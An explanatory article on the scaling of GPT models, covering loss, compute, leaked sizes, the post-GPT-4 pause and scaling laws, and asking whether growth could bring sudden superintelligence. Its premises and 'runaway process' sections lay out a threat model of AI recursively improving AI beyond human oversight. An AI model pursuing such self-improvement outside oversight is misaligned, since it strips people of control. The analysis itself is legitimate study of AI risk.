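# The growth of GPT models and the fear of sudden superintelligence

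## What is being scaled, and the argument for fear

GPT models are language models, programs that write by predicting what comes next in a text. They are built by the American company OpenAI. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and a transformer is a kind of neural network. OpenAI released the first GPT model in 2018 and GPT-6 in 2026. Over those eight years the models grew by orders of magnitude and went from writing a passable paragraph to solving open problems in mathematics. This record led some people to fear that another round or two of growth might produce, with little warning, a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

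Whether that follows depends on what exactly grows, and on what the growth improves.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

A GPT model handles text as tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which had about fifty thousand tokens in the models of 2020. To write, the software draws one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds.

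The probabilities come out of a very long chain of multiplications and additions, and the parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain. No engineer chooses them: they start out random, and training adjusts them. In a transformer they sit in a stack of layers, and each token passes up the stack as a list of numbers. For the standard design Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a handy approximation: the parameter count is twelve times the number of layers times the square of the list's length. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 layers and lists of 12,288 numbers, so the formula gives about 174 billion. The official figure, from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, is 175 billion. (The formula leaves out the parameters that encode the vocabulary.)

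In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model works through a very large body of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts all the parameters to make the actual tokens more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and the rules of arithmetic to the extent that they help it predict the next token, without anyone programming them in. The result is called the base model.

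Loss is the score for the exercise, and lower is better. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average the results. With invented probabilities, the sum goes like this:

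| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The average, 2.84, is the loss on this sentence. If the model had given "chocolate" a probability of 0.10, the loss would have been 2.61. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

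Perplexity is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, so the two carry the same information. A loss of 2.84 is a perplexity of about 17, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as an even choice among 17 tokens. Models do much better on more predictable text. OpenAI measured its base models on its own source code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and a recent model about 0.76, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report. Those losses are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1, and they mean that the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. The improvement is numerically modest, and much of the dispute about sudden superintelligence is about how much ability comes with a change of that size.

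People often say "perplexity" when they are quoting its logarithm, the loss. Any figure below 1 has to be the loss, since perplexity cannot go lower than 1. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures, treats the two as equivalent, and for most purposes they are. It also describes a language model as a "compressor". The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store that text with the model's help. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to about 1.4 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 1.1.

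Losses are comparable only when the test is the same. OpenAI's figures cover 13 base models tested on one fixed set of held-out code, meaning code kept out of training so that a model could not score well by memory (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). These figures cannot be compared with another company's figures on other text. Even splitting text into tokens differently changes the score, which the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives as an objection to using loss to compare companies.

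### Counting the computation

Besides parameters and tokens, a third quantity grows: training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues derive a rule for estimating it. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so four more. Hence:

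training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying the product of those two numbers by six gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take ten years on a machine doing a million billion operations every second. This rule is an approximation because it ignores the work of relating each token to the earlier ones in the text. That work adds less than 2% for GPT-3, which could take in 2,048 tokens at a time.

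Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training text, so a laboratory can spend the same compute budget on a large model and a little text or on a smaller model and a lot of text. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to model size, data and compute, are partly a guide to dividing that budget. Kaplan and colleagues found that enlarging the model while holding the data fixed, or the reverse, leads to diminishing returns. In the argument about superintelligence, "size" usually means model size, data and compute together.

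Mixture-of-experts models complicate the parameter count. In GPT-3, every token passes through essentially every parameter. In a mixture of experts, parts of each layer consist of many parallel blocks, the "experts", and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. The model's total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those used for any one token. A hypothetical model with 1 trillion total parameters and 50 billion active ones needs enough memory for the full trillion, but the compute rule uses only the active parameters. Using the total instead would overestimate the training compute twentyfold. Comparisons of size can mislead in the same way. Brown and colleagues called GPT-3 ten times larger than any earlier "non-sparse" model, a category that excludes mixtures of experts.

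### After pretraining

A base model only continues text. If it is given a question, it may well continue with four more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Turning it into an assistant takes further training. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), who trained over 100 small models to separate the effects of each training stage, list the usual order: pretraining, continued pretraining on more text, supervised fine-tuning (in which the model imitates example answers) and reinforcement learning.

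In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes whatever led to a good score more likely. The score may come from a test that the model's code has to pass, or from a judgement of how helpful an answer was. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be honest and harmless assistants. Jared Kaplan co-led the 2020 work and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Raschka instead says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply it.

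The two kinds of training differ greatly in how much the model learns from each token. In pretraining, the model gets the right answer for every token. In reinforcement learning on a long task, it gets only a pass or fail at the end of each attempt, which carries at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates this for o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, o3 succeeded half the time and probably wrote about a million tokens per attempt. Training on such tasks would yield less than one bit per million tokens generated.

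Yet the later stage can greatly change a model's capability, and pretraining loss does not measure that change. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. So a model can become markedly more capable without getting larger or changing its pretraining loss, which is the number the scaling laws predict.

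### The argument in five premises

The argument from growth to a sudden superintelligence goes as follows.

1. Models will keep growing, in parameters, data and compute.
2. Growth lowers loss by a predictable amount.
3. Lower loss brings new abilities, some of them abruptly.
4. At some size within reach, a model matches or passes humans.
5. Such a model speeds up AI research, which produces better models, which speed up research further, and progress runs away.

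Some evidence supports each premise. Models were already growing by 2020. Brown and colleagues list a series of transformer models that grew from 100 million parameters to 17 billion, then add their own, which is ten times the size of the last. They also note that every increase had brought better results. Kaplan and colleagues' main finding is that loss is predictable. It fell along smooth curves as they varied scale over more than seven orders of magnitude.

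But loss only measures a model's average error at guessing tokens, which isn't frightening in itself. The argument for fear also needs the third premise, which links loss to what a model can do. GPT-3 made that link vivid by learning new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, a skill nobody had designed in. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a discussion among researchers soon afterwards. Participants found it remarkable that such capabilities came merely from a larger model and more data, and several expected the trend to hold for much larger models.

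Pachocki matches OpenAI's loss figures to abilities. Fluent conversation came at a loss of about 0.99, usable step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91 with GPT-4, and breakthrough results on open mathematical problems at about 0.76. KIberblick reports that when the company switched to the model at 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single internal chat thread. Pachocki expects more field-changing abilities somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he does not know which. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligence for decades, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

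The second and third premises are more alarming together than apart, because a laboratory can predict its next model's loss to a decimal place or two and still not know what that model will be able to do.

OpenAI already claims something close to matching humans. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model likely marks the onset of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). That bar is well below superintelligence, because a system could beat most people at most paid work and still fall short of the best physicist at physics. To get from the fourth premise to a superintelligence, the argument needs either an abrupt step in ability large enough to carry a model all the way through the human range,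 or the fifth premise.

The fifth premise, which involves AI building better AI (recursive self-improvement), also has serious supporters. Pachocki thinks AI research itself could see a burst of advances like the one in mathematics, perhaps from 2027. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" because alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, is still so uncertain.

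### A jump from size and a runaway process

The five premises contain two different fears, and public debate often runs them together.

The first four describe a jump from size alone. A company trains a larger model in the ordinary way, and its loss falls about as far as the formulas predicted, but after that single training run the model has abilities far beyond those of the last one. Humans did all the research, and the model need not have improved anything. This would be a discontinuity, meaning a sudden advance that would have taken many years on the earlier trend.

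The fifth premise adds a feedback loop called the intelligence explosion, an idea much older than GPT models. Each generation of AI shortens the work of building the next, so progress speeds up through repetition, even if no single step is large. The models do not have to grow either. If AI systems doing AI research find a better training method, the next model can be more capable with the same number of parameters and the same chips.

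A person can fear either one without the other. Suppose someone thinks that abilities appear abruptly as loss falls, but that AI research depends mostly on scarce chips and slow experiments, which clever models cannot speed up much. That person should worry about the next big training run and not much about a runaway. Someone else may think that every ability improves smoothly at every size and still expect an explosion, because a smooth rise in skill at AI research eventually reaches the point where the loop sustains itself. This second argument does not need the abrupt part of the third premise, and it needs only a narrow version of the fourth, in which the model is good at AI research but may be mediocre at other things, such as law or cooking.

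Different evidence would also settle the two questions. To judge the risk of a jump from size, we need to know how abilities have changed from one model to the next, and whether anyone could have predicted the change from smaller models. The risk of a runaway process depends on how much AI speeds up research by doing part of it, and whether that gain grows or shrinks with each generation. The first could also lead to the second, since a surprisingly able model produced by size alone would be an obvious candidate to start the runaway process.

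## Parameter, data and compute figures from GPT-1 to GPT-6

OpenAI published the sizes of GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, but stopped doing so for its flagship models with GPT-4 in 2023. Outsiders have since relied on leaks, estimates and rumours of very uneven quality. In the table below, "leaked" means that someone outside the company published the figure as inside information. "Estimate" means that outsiders worked out a figure from indirect evidence such as hardware, prices or speed.

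| Model | Released | Parameters | Training text | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million (published) | over 7,000 books, 100 passes (published) | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ (published) |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion (published) | 40 gigabytes, passes unknown (published) | about 1.9 × 10²¹ (estimate) |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion (published) | 300 billion tokens (published) | 3.1 × 10²³ (published) |
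| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion total, 280 billion active (leaked) | 13 trillion tokens (leaked) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 200 billion (rough estimate) | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | undisclosed | undisclosed | about 2 × 10²⁶ (rough estimate) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | undisclosed | undisclosed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative estimate) |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |
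| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 10 trillion (rumour) | undisclosed | 9.4 × 10²⁶ (estimate) |

### The three published models

GPT-1 is small enough for its parameter count to be checked by hand. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2018) describes 12 layers that pass along lists of 768 numbers. Kaplan and colleagues' approximation, based on the number of layers and the list length, gives 85 million parameters. The model also needs a list of 768 numbers for each of its roughly 40,000 vocabulary entries, which adds 31 million. The total is within one per cent of the official 117 million. The vocabulary therefore accounts for more than a quarter of GPT-1's parameters, but only about a third of one per cent of GPT-3's, which is why the approximation can ignore it for GPT-3.

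GPT-1 was trained on about a billion words of unpublished books, which it went through 100 times. OpenAI's announcement put the compute at 0.96 petaflop/s-days, equivalent to a million billion operations a second for 23 hours. The actual run took a month on eight graphics cards.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced GPT-2, which had nearly the same design as GPT-1 but was larger, with 48 layers. They trained it on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users. They did not publish the training compute or the number of passes through the text. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that keeps a database of AI models, estimates the compute at about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. By the rule that compute is six times parameters times tokens, that corresponds to about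 210 billion tokens, or some twenty passes. If the true number of passes was ten, the estimate is twice the true figure.

For GPT-3's training text, Brown and colleagues filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web pages down to 570 gigabytes and added books, Wikipedia and a larger version of GPT-2's web collection. The pool came to about 500 billion tokens, and the model trained on 300 billion, in a mix that favoured the better sources. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but no more than half of the filtered web pages.

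Data figures can count either the distinct text in a training set or every token processed, including repeats. GPT-1 made a hundred passes over its training data, processing well over 100 billion tokens in total. GPT-3 processed less than three times as many tokens but was trained on about two hundred times as much distinct text. Popular charts of "training data" often mix the two measures.

### GPT-4 and the end of disclosure

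OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is about a hundred pages long but gives no figures for parameters, data or compute. It cites the "competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much before. Guesses circulated instead, including a widely shared one of 100 trillion parameters.

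Most people now use figures for GPT-4 from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter that published them in July 2023 without naming its sources. In its account, GPT-4 is a mixture of experts with 120 layers. It has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, plus about 55 billion parameters that every token uses, for a total of about 1.8 trillion. The routing network sends each token to two experts, so roughly 280 billion parameters are active per token, including the shared ones. The model was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, counting two passes through the ordinary text and four through the code.

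These figures are consistent with each other. Six times 280 billion active parameters times 13 trillion tokens is 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and SemiAnalysis separately reported about 25,000 Nvidia chips running for 90 to 100 days, which gives nearly the same compute. However, someone inventing the figures could also have made them consistent. Better support came in March 2024, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on stage that OpenAI's most advanced model had approximately 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips, so Huang may well have known the number, though he may also have been repeating the leak.

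Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP rests largely on the same leaked hardware details, so it is not an independent check. Compute is still probably the most reliable of the three figures for GPT-4, because an error in the number of experts would barely change it but would change the parameter total in proportion.

### What grew at each step

Readers can use these figures to calculate how much each generation grew. The token counts include repeats, and the GPT-2 count depends on Epoch AI's compute estimate.

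| Step | Years between | Parameters | Tokens processed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 0.7 | 13-fold | about 1.8-fold | about 23-fold |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 1.3 | 117-fold | about 1.4-fold | about 160-fold |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 2.8 | 10-fold total, 1.6-fold active | 43-fold | about 67-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 2.4 | unknown | unknown | about 3-fold |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 1.1 | unknown | unknown | about 14-fold |

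The 117-fold increase in parameters from GPT-2 to GPT-3 made people think that GPT models grow a hundredfold with each version. It was also the last jump in which nearly all the added compute went into making the model larger. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the added compute went overwhelmingly into training on more text. GPT-4 uses only 1.6 times as many parameters per token as GPT-3, but it was trained on 43 times as many tokens. A chart of total parameters alone would show a tenfold increase but not the larger growth in training text.

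After GPT-4, only the compute column can be filled in, and its figures stay flat for a long stretch before climbing steeply. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, finds that the compute used for notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, compute would have grown about 160-fold between GPT-4 and Astra, but the estimated growth is 45-fold. Even after a very large run in 2026, compute for OpenAI's flagship models has therefore grown more slowly since 2023 than compute for notable AI models has since 2010.

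### Why growth paused after GPT-4

GPT-4o, released fourteen months after GPT-4, was very probably smaller. In Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) used GPT-4o's price and output speed to estimate that it had about 200 billion parameters. This crude method depends on guesses about chips and profit margins, and the true number could easily be half or double that. But GPT-4o was much cheaper and faster than GPT-4, which is hard to explain if it used as many parameters per token. Each active parameter adds to the cost of answering every question, so for a company with hundreds of millions of users, a smaller model trained on more text can cost less over its lifetime.

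OpenAI also tried to build a larger model and had trouble. Orion was intended as the big successor to GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had made at least two large training runs for it, each lasting months, and that each had turned up new problems and fallen short of what the researchers wanted. By the newspaper's account, a six-month run could cost around half a billion dollars in computing alone. The Information had reported in October 2023 that OpenAI had dropped another model, Arrakis, which was meant to be cheaper to run and had fallen short. Arrakis was a failure of efficiency, though people sometimes wrongly cite it as a failure of size.

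By then the idea that pretraining had reached its limits was common. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) wrote of "growing evidence" for it and warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that more capable AI would come from larger scale.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The company called it its largest model so far, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, described it as "a giant, expensive model" that would not crush benchmarks. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, wrote that each half-step in version number meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. The table's figure of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is based on that ratio. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o.

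GPT-4.5's results were mixed. In OpenAI's own tests, it answered 62.5% of short factual questions correctly, against 38.2% for GPT-4o. On a contest for strong high-school mathematicians, it scored 36.7%, far above GPT-4o's 9.3%. But o3-mini, a small and cheap model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 87.3% on the same contest. Buyers who wanted a model for mathematics or code had little reason to pay for a larger one. OpenAI announced in April that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service, and did so in July.

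The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that larger models were still getting better. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5's base model scores about the same as the base model of GPT-5.5, which came out fourteen months later and was one of the strongest models of its time. GPT-4.5's large training run had made it much better at predicting text, which is the improvement that scaling laws describe, but it lacked the heavy reinforcement learning that GPT-5.5 later received.

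Part of the reason was hardware. To write quickly, a model should fit in the memory of a group of chips joined by very fast connections. The servers common in 2024 joined eight Nvidia chips with 640 gigabytes of memory in total. At one byte per parameter, a model of GPT-4's leaked size would fill almost three such servers, not counting the memory needed for the conversation. A much larger model is slow and expensive to run on them, which also hampers reinforcement learning, because the model must write enormous numbers of practice attempts. Nvidia's later racks join 72 chips and hold between 13 and 20 terabytes. Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, expects another wait of this kind. He thinks OpenAI will be able to offer all its users models of the size suited to 2026's training compute only once the generation of Nvidia racks after these is in place, mostly in 2029.

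The other reason was that spending on reasoning brought a better return than spending on pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose with the compute used for this training and with how long the model could write before it answered. Very little money had gone into either so far, so a tenfold increase was still affordable, whereas the next tenfold increase in pretraining required new data centres.

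GPT-5 followed from that calculation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI, under pressure to release something soon, had gained more from extending reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it would have from another giant pretraining run. The article predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute again, since reinforcement learning would soon require a lot of compute too. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but labels the number speculative. If this and the GPT-4.5 figure are both roughly right, GPT-5 used about a third as much compute as GPT-4.5, although many people had expected it to be the next hundredfold jump.

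### Equal loss, unequal ability

The clearest evidence that capability kept growing during the pause is the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, the successor to o1, at nearly equal loss. The scores of 127 and 149 that Lorica gives for them are on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's own table has 129 and 147, with a margin of a few points on each. (The index changes a little as Epoch AI adds benchmarks, and OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4o.)

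According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score among models that do not reason at length rose by about 6 points a year, and since reasoning models arrived the best score has risen by 14 points a year. At the older pace, the gain of 18 to 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken three years or more. It took less than one, from GPT-4o's release in May 2024 to o3's first announcement that December.

It is harder to say how much of that came from reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's analysis of whether progress had sped up, three changes came within the same few months: heavier reinforcement learning, models that write out their reasoning, and more compute spent on each answer. Their effects are difficult to separate because a model that has learned to reason well also makes good use of extra compute.

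Models from other developers also improve at equal loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with the same base loss and found that their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the frontier of all open-weight reasoning models, with a range of 35% to 75%. This means about half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in next-token prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

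Compute turns out to be a poor guide to ability as well, once models come from different companies and years. These three have almost the same score in Epoch AI's table:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ (likely) | 150 |

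Compute falls about fiftyfold from top to bottom. DeepSeek came last and could draw on another eight months of published methods, but it also used less than half the compute of GPT-4. OpenAI has a similar example in gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model it released in August 2025. Unusually, OpenAI published the model's size, which is 117 billion parameters, about 5 billion of them active. The model is smaller than GPT-3 by either count and scores 11 points above GPT-4o.

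The fastest progress in OpenAI's record up to 2025 did not come from size, so it is a poor basis for predicting a sudden jump from the next larger model. But someone watching only for a giant new model would have missed o3.

### The large runs of 2026

Pretraining progress stalled for a time, then resumed. Raschka maintained through 2025 that pretraining was still improving and had merely become boring. OpenAI's loss figures only partly support this. Mowshowitz finds little difference among the base models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a span of almost three years, except for GPT-4.5. Starting with GPT-5.3, released in February 2026, each new base model has been better than the last, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 is very large.

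Little information is available about GPT-5.5 besides its release date and its score of 159 in Epoch AI's table. The news aggregator gentic.news linked it to a project called Spud, with a new architecture and a new mix of data, and reported that OpenAI had shut down its video generator Sora to free up compute for the launch. This would be consistent with OpenAI returning to large training runs, but it is weak evidence.

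OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review published the same day, calls it the first model to come out of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. Its estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP makes it the largest training run in Epoch AI's database, with 14 times the compute of GPT-5 and more than ten million times that of GPT-1. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (2026), the model scores 166 on the ECI, against 162 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

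A rival may have trained a larger model than the largest in the database without outsiders being able to tell. About half of the notable models there have no compute figure, as Our World in Data points out, and many of these are the newest leading models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The parameter count of 10 trillion deserves much less trust. It circulated before the launch, for instance in 新智元's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, an article by a Chinese technology outlet that passed on claims by leakers on social media. The article gives the size of Spud as about 4 trillion "tokens" and that of Astra as about "10T", so parameters may have been confused with training data. Loss figures published since then also contradict its claim that every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5 was built on the old GPT-4o base. Ten trillion parameters would fit in a single 72-chip rack at one byte each, so the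 figure is plausible but unconfirmed. If the number is right, Astra has about 5.6 times as many parameters as GPT-4, which came out three and a half years earlier.

The article also mentions an even larger run, called Doug, for the end of 2026. OpenAI's loss figures include an unreleased internal model that is better than GPT-6.2, but no public information connects it to Doug.

### Looped layers

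Astra may also break the link between parameters and compute in a new way. According to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, The Information reported two days before the launch that the model has a "looped" design. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) still treats the architectural details as rumours.

An ordinary transformer passes each token through its stack of layers once. A looped transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block, one or more times, before producing a prediction. This makes the model effectively deeper without adding parameters. 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) cites work from Google in which a block of *k* layers, run *L* times, nearly matched an ordinary model with *k* × *L* layers on many reasoning tasks. It also claims that a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters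 performed like one with 50 billion. The underlying paper, *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), claims only that the small model, with enough loops, uses as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model, and that its results improve as the loops increase.

For counting purposes, that is exactly the trouble. The rule from GPT-3's day assumes that each token meets each active parameter once. If it meets them *r* times on average, the rule becomes

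training compute ≈ 6 × *r* × active parameters × tokens

and a parameter count without *r* says little about what the training cost.

In reply to the reports, Pachocki said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is at most about twice that of GPT-4. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, as SemiAnalysis reported, each token in Astra passes through at most about 240 layers, counting repeats. That could mean 120 layers run twice, 60 layers run four times, or more layers with hardly any looping. Latent.Space calls the model "lightly looped", which suggests a small *r*.

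The following token counts assume that the compute estimate and the rumoured 10 trillion parameters are both right, and that all the compute went into pretraining. If every parameter were active and each layer ran once, Astra would have trained on about 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than GPT-4. If one parameter in eight were active, the total would be 125 trillion tokens, or 63 trillion if the model also ran every layer twice. Some of the compute actually went into reinforcement learning, which lowers all three counts by an unknown amount.

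Raschka would like to see OpenAI's loss figures plotted against training compute instead of release dates. Outsiders cannot draw that chart with any confidence because they have loss figures but no reliable compute figures for most of the models since GPT-4. Astra's base model predicts text far better than GPT-5.2's did, but only OpenAI can work out how much of the improvement came from a larger training run and how much came from better methods at the same size.

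## The scaling laws and what they predict

Raschka would like to see a chart of loss against training compute. Kaplan and colleagues drew one for small models in 2020, and its nearly straight lines became the scaling laws that laboratories used for planning. The argument's second premise, that growing a model lowers its loss by a predictable amount, rests on those lines and on later corrections to them.

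### The laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, the size of GPT-2. (They left the vocabulary parameters out of the count, which later turned out to matter.) The training text was an enlarged version of GPT-2's web collection, in samples of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss, *L*, followed a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, as long as nothing else held the model back:

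| What grows | Fitted law | A tenfold increase multiplies loss by |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | *L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076 | 0.84 |
| Tokens of data, *D* | *L* = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095 | 0.80 |
| Compute, *C*, in petaflop/s-days | *L* = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050 | 0.89 |

In a power law, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by the same factor, whatever the starting point. The exponents here are small, so loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.00 would go to 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times, and 2.12 with a thousand times, a total reduction of 29%.

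GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and 117^−0.076 is about 0.70. With the constant in the table, the predicted loss falls from 2.30 to 1.60. This calculation assumes that only size limits the model, but researchers found two years later that GPT-3 had another limit.

Much of the excitement came from how little the gains depended on a model's shape or the test text. A model with 6 layers that represented each token with 4,288 numbers came within 3% of the loss of a GPT-2-shaped model with 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per token. Loss on books and Wikipedia articles fell in parallel with loss on the web pages. A laboratory could apparently get a better model by spending more money, without any new design idea.

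Kaplan and colleagues also recommended how to divide compute between model size and training text. They estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. A laboratory with ten times the compute should therefore make the model about five times larger, train it on only about twice as much text, and stop while the loss is still about 10% above the level it would reach with longer training. GPT-3 followed soon after and fits this pattern, since it grew almost entirely in parameters. Other companies then trained models of 178, 280 and 530 billion parameters, all on roughly 300 billion tokens.

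### Where the lines had to stop

No text is perfectly predictable, because a writer can usually choose between several words, so loss cannot reach zero and the lines have to flatten eventually. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data, but they noticed that their laws contradict each other when extended far enough beyond it.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommends increasing training text slowly, roughly as compute to the power 0.26. The data law gives the lowest loss that a model of any size can reach on a given amount of text. With text growing that slowly, this limit falls only as compute to the power −0.03, while under the compute law loss falls as compute to the power −0.05. Eventually, the loss predicted by the compute law drops below the limit set by the data law.

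"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) put the crossing, where its predictions for compute and data begin to conflict, at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, give or take a factor of ten. The paper described this point as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days that same year, more than a third of the compute at the crossing. GPT-4's estimated compute is about 24 times the crossing value, so the 2020 laws in their original form could not have held all the way to GPT-4.

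"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" conjectures that a model at the crossing would have extracted all the reliable information in its text. A loss of 1.7 would then roughly measure how unpredictable the text itself is.

### The Chinchilla correction

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) overturned earlier advice about model size. The researchers, at Google's DeepMind laboratory, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

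One set of experiments used nine fixed compute budgets. For each budget, models of different sizes were trained, the smaller ones on more text and the larger ones on less. Plotted against model size, the loss for each budget formed a U-shaped curve, with the lowest loss at an intermediate size. Smaller models couldn't learn everything in their text, and larger ones had too little text to make use of their size. As the budget grew, the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens both rose roughly as the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 3.2 times larger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

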